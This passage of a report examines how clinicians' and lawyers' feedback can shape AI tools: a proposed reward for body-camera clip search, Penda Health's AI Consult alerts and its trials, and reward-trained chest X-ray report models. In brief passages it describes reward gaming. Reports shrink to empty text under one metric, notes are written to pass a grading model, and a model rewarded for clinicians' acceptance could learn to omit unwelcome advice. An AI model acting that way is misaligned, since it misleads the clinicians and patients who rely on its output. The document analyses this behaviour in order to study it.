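A defender office might begin with 50 hours of footage from closed cases and a list of questions its lawyers have asked, such as when an officer first asks for permission to search. Lawyers would have to watch all 50 hours, because if they marked only the clips a model returned, they would repeat the New Jersey tool's problem and learn nothing about what the model missed. Watching the footage once would take one person more than a week of full-time work, and getting a second opinion on the difficult clips would add more time.

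The model would answer each question with start and end times. A lawyer would delete the wrong clips, add the missing ones and adjust the times of the rest. She would also need a way to mark footage that was too unclear to answer the question. Srbinovska and colleagues gave their annotators a label for windows of footage too dark, blurred or obstructed to show the setting, and the annotators used it for 19% of the windows. Without that option, lawyers would have to guess, and a model trained on their answers would learn to guess too.

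Developers would then turn the corrections into a reward. They could count a clip as correct if it overlaps enough with a moment the lawyer marked:

overlap = seconds in both / seconds in either

Mustafa and Husain require an overlap of at least 0.3. If the lawyer marks 12:10 to 12:30 and the model returns 12:00 to 12:20, the two clips share ten of the 30 seconds they cover together, which gives 0.33 and passes. A model that returned a whole two-minute recording for that 20-second moment would score 0.17 and get no reward.

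The reward for one answer could be

*R* = *m* / (*m* + *a f* + *b n*)

where *m* is the number of correct clips, *f* the number of wrong ones and *n* the number of moments missed. The weights *a* and *b* set the cost of each kind of error. When both are 0.5, *R* is the same as F1. An answer that correctly returns nothing would need a separate rule giving it a reward of 1.

Suppose a lawyer has marked four moments. One answer contains four clips, three of them correct, so it has one wrong clip and misses one moment. Another contains ten clips and finds all four moments. Under F1 the first answer scores 0.75 and the second 0.57, so training would favour the answer that missed something. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.9, one miss counts as much as nine wrong clips. The first answer still scores 0.75, but the second scores 0.87, and a group method such as GRPO would make the more complete answer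 more likely. Defenders should choose these weights, since they know how many useless clips they would watch to avoid missing a good one.

To test the model fairly, the office would have to set aside whole cases. Clips from one arrest share the same people, street and lighting, so a model trained on some of them would do unusually well on the others. Some test cases should also come from a different police force, since Srbinovska and colleagues note that models often do worse on footage from another department or type of camera. The test needs to be fairly large, because even if the test cases contained 60 marked moments and the trained model found them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%. The office should also run the untrained model on the same cases to see whether its lawyers' work made any difference.

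Confidentiality would limit all of this. The footage usually came from the prosecution, but the lawyers' questions and corrections are more sensitive because they reveal what the defence is looking for. Warren and Salehi caution that defenders may be wary of systems that could accidentally pass data to prosecutors. An office would have to keep the corrections, and any model trained on them, on machines it controls and away from vendors that also serve the police. It would also have to leave out cases where an agreement with prosecutors forbids the use of AI.

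The simplest way to start might be with public footage, like the recordings in *EgoPolice*, and questions that defenders write for the purpose. This would not expose any client's case. But published recordings tend to show severe incidents, as Mustafa and Husain found with theirs, so they would give a model too few examples of the routine encounters that make up most of a misdemeanour lawyer's work.

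## A clinical safety net designed with clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic chain, has a published routine for turning users' corrections into changes to AI Consult, its program for checking clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. None of the body-camera tools for defenders has a published routine of this kind. Penda's 16 clinics are open day and night and together record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

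Penda had used simpler software for this before. In 2019 and 2020 it added reminders about some common conditions to its electronic records. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. But fixed rules cover only the conditions someone has written them for, whereas a general language model can comment on any visit.

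### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of advice and got GPT-4o's comments on her notes. Early users complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added an option that limited them to one paragraph. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) counted 75,519 requests between February and the start of October 2024. Clinicians chose the short answer for 61% of them and the long one for 15%.

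The same team interviewed or observed 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers. Most liked having a second opinion, and 13 said it saved them time they used to spend consulting colleagues. Seven recalled early scepticism or a fear that the tool would replace them. The most common complaints about the advice concerned local knowledge. The model recommended drugs that are not available in Kenya, and it mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic.

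The button was a weakness because some clinicians pressed it only for cases they found difficult, so the tool could not help a clinician who was confident and wrong. Penda puts uptake of this version at about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues analysed the system logs and found that uptake rose from 4% in February to 47% in September, so Penda's figure may date from the following months.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had requested the long answer. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers judged that 7.8% of the answers contained potentially harmful advice and that 2.5% raised a major safety concern.

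Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards. When the team re-examined the major concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement. Most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

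This also matters for the review's most worrying result. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes 58% of the time, but clinicians reduced the risk in only 22% of visits where their first notes contained a risk. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a clinician "follows" an endorsement of her own mistake by doing nothing, but has to change her plan to follow good advice.

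### When to call the model

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically, without the clinician pressing a button. At several points in every visit, the record system sends the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and shows the clinician a colour. Green is a tick that needs no action. Yellow is a bell she can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up she has to acknowledge before she can go on, though she can keep her original plan.

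Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, gives an example in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She was treating a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

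Penda's clinical quality team specified this version and tested it with the IT staff before clinicians used it with patients. Deciding when to run the model's check took several attempts. If the check runs too early, it flags problems in half-written notes. Penda first considered running it when the clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change.

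The team decided to call the model when a clinician finished typing in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moved elsewhere. But if a red alert about an earlier field appeared while she was still typing her notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field. The system then checked her unfinished notes, found them incomplete and produced another red alert. Engineers fixed this so that acknowledging an alert no longer called the model.

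Some problems appeared only in real use. Penda staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and saw that alerts were arriving late because too many simultaneous requests were slowing the system. Engineers rewrote the code and got the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reason at length before answering, because their advice, even if better, might arrive after the patient had left.

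Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so no alert could arrive in time. Instead of changing the software, Penda coached them to write during the visit. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this was a major change for some clinicians.

### How serious a gap must be

Clinicians who see too many unimportant alerts start to dismiss the important ones too. Korom and colleagues found that avoiding this alert fatigue depended heavily on where Penda set the boundaries between green, yellow and red.

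Penda set those boundaries in the prompt, which describes the clinic, summarises Kenyan guidelines, defines each colour and gives examples of notes that should receive it. The team added examples with missing vital signs so that such notes would get a red alert. It insisted on this because clinicians can't properly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without basics such as temperature and pulse.

Patient histories were harder because, in early tests, the model gave red alerts for many details that clinicians had left out. The details were reasonable to ask about, but acting on every alert would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians recorded histories, so the team chose a more lenient threshold. Clinicians' complaints led to similar changes after launch. For example, the tool had flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take, according to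 OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

Testing also changed the colours. The first design had only red pop-ups, which left no way to mention a less serious problem without interrupting, so Penda added the yellow bell. Clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming, and the green tick showed them they could carry on.

A more lenient threshold makes a tool easier to tolerate, but it can also let mistakes through. The trade-off seems to have been acceptable here, because errors in history-taking later fell by 32%, more than any other kind. Nobody tested the stricter version on a comparable group, so it might have reduced these errors further, or clinicians might have stopped reading the alerts.

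Clinicians still complained after the changes. In a survey after the 2025 study, one described getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another wanted fewer prompts. Penda responds to these complaints by editing the instructions or the rules for calling the model, and never changes the model's weights.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

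On 30 January 2025 Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode". It checked their notes and recorded the alerts it would have given, but didn't show them to the clinicians.

The first month was an induction period. Clinicians had some training at the start, and Penda collected their complaints through surveys and online meetings while it adjusted the prompts. Clinicians could also give each response a thumbs up or down. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, compared with 4% to 7% in later weeks.

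But clinicians were ignoring many of the red alerts. Penda tracked this with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound.

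From 1 March, Penda therefore began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic explained how to use the tool well, managers discussed cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care, and clinicians who rarely responded got individual coaching. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

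That is a large change in a few weeks, but the measure doesn't distinguish a clinician who rejects an alert for a good reason from one who never reads it. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool had a rate of zero, so they had cleared every red alert, presumably including some mistaken ones. They could have cleared some of them by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's treatment.

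The ranking also shows the limits of the clinicians' influence. Their complaints changed the thresholds, but Penda's clinical leaders chose the measure and decided how to use it. In the terms used for the Norwegian projects, the frontline clinicians were closer to being consulted than to sharing control.

### Fewer errors on paper

The 2025 study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

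The reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors come from the seven weeks of active deployment. They amount to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Errors remained very common. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it does not undermine the result much, but it does make the exact error rates doubtful.

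A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only what clinicians had written. AI Consult reads the notes and prompts clinicians to complete them. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the tool group and 490 in the other. A clinician who asked every patient about allergies but recorded the answer only when prompted would seem to make fewer errors with the tool. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from better record-keeping. This is a better explanation for fewer gaps in patient histories than for fewer wrong prescriptions, which the notes would show in either group.

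Language models that graded the same kind of notes found a larger benefit from the tool than the physicians did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. The automatic grader of the psychiatric interviewer was also too generous. Korom and colleagues suggest that notes written to satisfy one language model may also score well with another.

Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which any part of the notes was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the rate in shadow mode stayed between 45% and 50%. They were avoiding problems before the tool pointed them out. Again, they could have been learning to treat patients better, to write notes that pass the model's checks, or both.

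All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered the survey said it had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But 37% of those with the tool didn't answer, and they may have been less enthusiastic. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

The routine follow-up calls found no significant difference in how patients felt, but only about 40% of patients answered them. Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). This may be because some patients look elsewhere for an antibiotic after a careful clinician refuses to prescribe one.

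Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and its quality team found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. The two deaths among these reports show why it matters that clinicians see the alerts. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without access. The tool had produced red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with access during the induction period. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

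OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, helped analyse and report the results, and advised Penda on developing the tool further. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. The raters didn't know which group each note came from, which protects against some kinds of bias, and OpenAI published the analysis code. Outsiders still can't check the patient data, so an independent trial was a sensible next step.

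### A trial that followed the patients

That trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients by mid-July.

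The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures.

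Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and a ratio below 1 means those odds were lower with the tool.

So the raw figures lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted one leans in its favour. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is

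(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

where 4,591 and 4,560 are the patients whose treatment did not fail.

### How both figures can be right

This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen when the two groups contain different mixes of patients. Suppose the tool reduces failures by a fifth at each of two clinics.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
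| Clinic B | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall, because most of its patients are at clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the tool. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

The mix of clinics differed greatly between the real groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the control group. In the earlier rollout, Penda had divided the clinicians within each clinic, but the trial's description of its randomisation doesn't include this step. The uneven mix of clinics is therefore the most likely reason for the reversal, though differences between individual clinicians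 could also have contributed.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate but is still uncertain, with an interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. NPR reported the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and rightly added that the decrease was not statistically significant.

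The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these 14 results are not independent confirmations. There were only 196 failures in all, or about 12 per clinic. With so little data for each clinic, the statistical model pulls every clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Sound advice, partly followed

The trial found clearer improvements in the notes. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated those with the tool higher. The odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis, 71% greater for the treatment plan and 68% greater for the completeness of the notes. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

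The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged about 92% of the advice to be entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Alert fatigue, which clinicians had complained about in the earlier survey, is one possible reason. The medicine might also have been out of stock, or the patient might have refused a test or already been on her way home. A panel that reads the notes afterwards can't see such reasons unless the clinician recorded them, so some of the 71.6% of responses that the panel thought unjustified may have been sensible.

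Advice can also be correct but not very useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest are rarely wrong. This is compatible with the panel's 92%, because a clinician who has already thought of something gains nothing from a reminder but still has to read it.

The review does not cover the mistakes that the tool missed, because the panel looked only at red alerts. The 2025 study gives some idea of how common these were. Physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where its last verdict on the treatment was green. The treatment error rate was higher, at 68.1%, among visits that ended in red, so the colours are informative, but a green verdict was far from an assurance that the treatment was right.

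### Why patients may not have done better

The trial was too small to settle whether the tool helps patients a little, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from an advisory tool. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned, although the researchers say failures were rarer than expected. On their assumptions, it would take roughly 40,000 patients to confirm a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5% (an odds ratio of 0.77). Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

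There may also have been little room for improvement. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and had given them guideline reminders for years. A weaker clinic might gain more from the tool, but it might also lack the computers, internet connection and managers that Penda used to make the tool work.

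The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The clinicians shared clinics, and one in the earlier study had noticed that the better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without access. Many of the same people presumably took part in both studies. If the trial reassigned them, some of its control group had just spent up to 11 weeks learning from the alerts. Any such benefit would make the difference between the groups smaller than the tool's full effect.

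Another possible cause is that clinicians had less support for using the tool. The trial added no incentives to use it, whereas the benefits in the earlier study grew after Penda began coaching and ranking people. A trial with the same support might have found a larger effect. It would have tested the tool and the management campaign together, which is arguably what a clinic would be buying.

The least favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Clinicians with the tool could copy its suggestions into their records, and the physicians who rated the diagnoses and treatment plans were reading those records. The trial found little change in the specific decisions it measured. Among patients with a high fever, 76% of the tool group and 79% of the control group received antibiotics, a difference well within chance. Clinicians with the tool were also no more likely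 to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. The comparison of new diagnoses covered about 5,600 adults, but the treatment comparisons covered only 315 patients with a high fever and 285 newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, too few to rule out a useful effect. Together, the results suggest caution about the large improvement in the ratings.

Someone has to examine the patient as well as the record to tell whether care has improved or only the paperwork. In a study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, then could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined the patients and assessed the plans without knowing which had been written with the feedback. The study also used laboratory tests, whose results don't depend on how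 well anyone writes.

The tool might be worth having even if its effect on patients is small, because running the model cost four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the tool group. The team added the analysis of this saving after seeing the main results, and it leaves out the costs of building the software and training staff. The saving is a reason to study costs properly in a larger trial.

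### What the clinicians' feedback added

Neither study can show how much the clinicians' feedback contributed, because neither had a group that used a version built without clinicians.

The closest test of the design work is a comparison of the induction period with the months that followed. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first period and 12.7% in the second. But by the second period, Penda had revised the prompts, made the system faster and begun its campaign for uptake, and the clinicians had had a month's practice. Any of these could explain the improvement. The margins of error also overlap (−3.0% to 11.1% in the first period and 6.8% to 18.3% in the second), so part of the difference may be chance. Korom and colleagues credit active deployment, which is plausible given how quickly clinicians began to clear red alerts, but they can't separate its effect from those of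 the other changes.

The two versions of the tool don't make a clean comparison either. Version 2 solved the main problem with version 1, which was that clinicians had to know when they needed help. That lesson came from watching people use version 1's button, but a good designer might have learned it from earlier research on clinical alerts, which had already found that automatic advice works better than advice on request.

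Penda could test at low cost whether the clinicians' feedback improved the alerts. It could run the first version 2 prompt and the current one in shadow mode, using the same model and the same notes, and ask physicians which alerts were correct and worth an interruption. This would not affect any patients. To find out whether the revisions also changed what clinicians do, Penda could randomly assign half of them to each prompt.

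Developers could also train a model on the clinicians' reactions. In the 2025 study alone, clinicians with the tool received 155,450 responses and rated 19,493 of them, and the system stored their notes from before and after each alert. These records resemble the data used for preference training, but training on them would be risky. Because 94.5% of the ratings were positive, they do little to distinguish good advice from bad. Rewarding the model whenever a clinician accepted its advice would be worse. If the trial's panel was even roughly right about how often clinicians wrongly resisted a red alert, the model would learn to stop mentioning things they didn't want to hear.

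Revising a prompt is slower than training a model on feedback, but it lets a person judge each complaint before anything changes. Penda's team could decide that a child's missing blood pressure didn't deserve an alert, but still require one when clinicians left out vital signs they were supposed to record. A training algorithm would need a physician's verdict on each alert to make the same distinction, and the trial has 1,000 such verdicts.

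## Chest X-ray reports and the substitutes for radiologists' feedback

Researchers who train models to write chest X-ray reports are as short of expert feedback as Penda is, and most of them use a formula or another model instead.

Vision-language models draft the chest X-ray report that a radiologist would otherwise write. The report's findings section describes what is visible, and its impression gives the overall conclusion. The models learn from archives such as MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 studies from a Boston hospital, each with the report a radiologist wrote at the time.

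A model can learn how chest X-ray reports sound without learning to read the image. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) presents one draft as an example of improvement because it contains more clinical detail. The draft describes a large collection of fluid around the patient's right lung, then describes it as small to moderate. It also says that the X-ray doesn't show the end of the stomach tube, though the hospital's radiologist had located it in the middle of the stomach.

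A model can learn radiologists' judgement from archived reports, a panel's earlier ratings of other reports, or verdicts on the model's own drafts. Only verdicts on its own drafts can reveal mistakes peculiar to that model, but they are the most expensive to collect.

### Six radiologists and 200 reports

RadCliQ is a formula that predicts how many errors radiologists would find in a report. In December 2025, Gundersen and colleagues used it to train RadVLM, which writes the findings section from a single front-view X-ray. The radiologists who contributed to the formula had finished their work about three years earlier and had never seen a report by RadVLM.

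The public *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* contains the judgements of six radiologists, who compared 200 candidate reports with the originals for 50 X-rays, four per X-ray. They counted errors of six types, such as an invented finding, a missed finding or a wrong location, and marked each error as clinically significant or not. The candidates were real reports on other patients, which RadCliQ's developers had picked from the archive because they resembled the originals.

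The developers then looked for the combination of automatic scores that best predicted the radiologists' counts. An early version used two scores:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559*b* − 0.526*g*

Here *b* is BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the candidate shares with the original, and *g* is RadGraph F1, which compares the medical terms in the two reports and the relations between them. Both scores are expressed in standard deviations from the average. The formula predicts 1.64 errors for a report with average scores, and about 0.56 for one that scores one standard deviation above average on both.

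The later version of RadCliQ also uses BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, and CheXbert, which checks both reports for 14 common observations. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, concludes that RadCliQ matches radiologists' judgement more closely than any of its parts does. The match is still loose, as the early version explained about 42% of the variation in error counts, even on the 200 reports the developers used to fit it.

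The panel's task also differed from RadVLM's. Panel members judged impressions, whereas RadVLM writes findings. They compared one text with another and took the original as correct. Because the formula predicts the total number of errors, missing a collapsed lung is penalized no more than a slip that would not affect the patient.

*GREEN* (2024) argues that a single number doesn't show what is wrong with a report. It introduces a rival measure that instead uses a language model to list the clinically significant errors.

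### Training RadVLM on the formula

Gundersen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general model with eight billion parameters, on more than a million image-text examples to make an updated RadVLM. They then trained RadVLM with reinforcement learning. It wrote eight reports for each X-ray, RadCliQ scored each one against the original report, and GRPO made the higher-scoring reports in the group more likely.

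Over 300 steps of 512 X-rays each, the model wrote about 1.2 million reports, roughly a thousand for every assessment the six radiologists had made. At one minute per report, a radiologist would need about ten years of full-time work to assess them all.

The team also trained versions that write out their reasoning before the report, and gave the unmodified Qwen3-VL the same reinforcement learning. Lower scores are better on RadCliQ, while higher scores are better on the other two measures.

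| Model | RadCliQ | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM before reinforcement learning | 1.14 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| RadVLM after | 0.86 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| RadVLM with reasoning, after | 0.87 | 25.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-VL before | 1.67 | 10.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL after | 1.05 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-VL with reasoning, before | 1.63 | 10.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL with reasoning, after | 1.12 | 21.0 | 24.7 |

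Reinforcement learning helped every model, but explicit reasoning added almost nothing. This may be because RadVLM learned to reason from examples that a larger model wrote after being given the correct answer. Such examples may have taught RadVLM to justify a conclusion rather than reach one. Gundersen and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to design the examples, which would involve them directly in the training.

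The rise in RadVLM's GREEN score is the best evidence that it learned more than how to score well on RadCliQ, because GREEN was not part of the reward. Longer reports tend to score higher on GREEN, but RadVLM's average report shrank from 207 characters to 171, so length does not explain the gain.

The improvement was smaller for rare conditions. On a version of the CheXbert score that weights all 14 labels equally, RadVLM rose from 30.5 to 33.4, still below two older models that scored about 39. Getting better at rare conditions does little to raise a reward averaged over ordinary X-rays, because those conditions seldom appear in them.

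The results depended heavily on which formula the team used as the reward. RadGraph F1 alone rewarded reports with very little content, and the average report shrank to 93 characters. The RadGraph F1 score rose only slightly, from 19.0 to 20.1, while GREEN fell from 29.1 to 23.5. RadGraph F1 is one component of RadCliQ, where radiologists' opinions helped determine its weight.

RadVLM also learned to draw boxes around parts of the image, such as an abnormality or the area a phrase refers to. The reward depended on how much its box overlapped a reference box, with partial credit for a near miss. The score for locating abnormalities rose from 44.2 to 45.9, and the score for locating phrases taken from a Spanish collection of reports rose from 59.0 to 63.0. Overlap is a much safer reward than a text score because users want little more from this task than a box in the right place.

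Gundersen and colleagues measured all of this automatically. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a separate assessment of RadVLM, found a RadGraph F1 of 0.251 (25.1 on the scale above) on another collection of X-rays. That score is typical of current systems, but nobody has validated a minimum score for a report to be good enough to use.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

Direct preference optimisation needs pairs of reports, one preferred to the other. Samokhin and colleagues create the pairs without asking anyone to compare reports. For each X-ray, the preferred report is the original, and the rejected one is the original report on a different patient, picked at random. This teaches the model that a report should fit its image. The method takes no expert time, which the team gives as a main advantage.

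The method improved clinical scores by up to 5%. MAIRA-2, the strongest model the team tried, improved from 0.909 to 0.932 on the Boston X-rays and from 0.674 to 0.707 on another large collection. These are RadCliQ scores, inverted so that higher is better. On a smaller collection from Indiana, three of the five models got worse. The team attributes this to differences in reporting style, which suggests that the models partly learned how particular hospitals write.

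Random pairs also include some misleading training examples. A report on one healthy patient may accurately describe another, yet training treats it as the wrong answer. Samokhin and colleagues assume that fully identical cases are rare, but two reports can be equally acceptable without being identical.

A more common approach treats the original report as better than the model's own draft. But the two differ in wording as well as in facts, as the two versions of the discharge summary did. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, try to separate the factual differences from the stylistic ones. A program lists the draft's invented findings, omissions and contradictions. GPT-4o then rewrites the draft to fix those errors while keeping its style, and the rewritten version becomes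 the preferred report.

On the Boston X-rays, the full method raised one model's F1 for the 14 CheXbert labels from 0.627 to 0.654. When GPT-4o corrected drafts without the program's list, the F1 was only 0.615, lower than with no preference training. For a separate set of endoscopy reports, endoscopists labelled the data used to train the program to recognise medical terms. They influenced the model's preference training through this program, which checks the drafts, rather than by ranking reports.

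Other teams rely on the original report in similar ways. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), a language model corrects the draft one finding at a time, using the original as a factual reference. In *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025), the model writes candidate reports, automatic measures are used to select the best ones, and the process repeats.

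MMedPO, an earlier method, uses curated preference pairs and weights each pair by its clinical relevance. In *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) argue that curating such data is slow and expensive, and that a model trained on it does poorly on other kinds of data. They add that comparing two texts doesn't check either one against the image. Their alternative, VALOR, replaces preference pairs with rewards. It first rewards reports that resemble the original, then adds a reward from a second model that estimates how well each report matches the X-ray.

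VALOR's F1 score for the 14 labels was 63.7 on the Boston X-rays, compared with 58.7 for MMedPO, and 57.2 on the Indiana collection, compared with 49.8. Most of the advantage came from the first stage, since VALOR had already reached 61.9 and 55.8 before the image comparison began. Training collapsed when the team applied the clinical part of the reward at every step, and applying it too often pushed the model towards short, overly cautious phrases.

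These figures don't show which method is better. Hu and colleagues also tested MMedPO, which raised their model's score from 0.627 to 0.639, a smaller gain than their own method produced. Each team adapted the other's method to its own setup and found that its own scored higher, and the two teams used different starting models. Bose and colleagues also give VALOR's BLEU score on the Boston X-rays as 13.5 in one comparison and 24.3 in another.

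Reports of models trained on radiologists' own rankings or corrections are hard to find. The saving from using substitutes is easy to estimate, but none of the teams described here trained a second version on pairs that radiologists had chosen. Their results therefore show that substitutes can improve a model, but not whether radiologists' own preferences would have improved it more, and by how much.

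### What radiologists thought of the results

Samokhin and colleagues asked a radiologist with 15 years' experience to compare the model's reports from before and after the random-pair training. In 100 cases, the radiologist preferred the report from after training 33 times and the one from before seven times, and had no preference in 60. A split of 33 to seven is very unlikely to be chance. The comparison reflects only one person's opinion, on X-rays from the Boston archive, but it is direct evidence that a cheap substitute for radiologists' feedback can produce improvements a radiologist notices.

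Most evaluations instead compare the model's report with the original, which tests something different. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), six physicians compared reports for ten X-rays without knowing which were the model's. Their votes were almost even, slightly favoring the model's. This is encouraging for the finished system, though ten X-rays is a very small sample. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the physicians didn't see reports the model wrote before that training.

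Ratings differ most between normal and abnormal X-rays. In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a panel of radiologists assessed Flamingo-CXR, a report-writing model. For 77.7% of X-rays from inpatients and outpatients, at least half the panel considered the model's report at least as good as the original. The figure was 94% when there was nothing relevant to find, but only 56.1% in intensive care, where patients are sicker and reports have more tubes and lines to describe. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a similar gap for MedGemma, Google's open medical model. Evaluators rated 68% of its reports on normal X-rays as equal or superior to the originals, but only 49% on abnormal ones.

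MedGemma also shows how hard it is to predict a radiologist's opinion from automatic scores. In Gundersen and colleagues' comparison, the trained RadVLM beat MedGemma on every automatic measure. But the evaluators who judged MedGemma's reports haven't seen RadVLM's, so it is unclear whether they would prefer RadVLM's reports.

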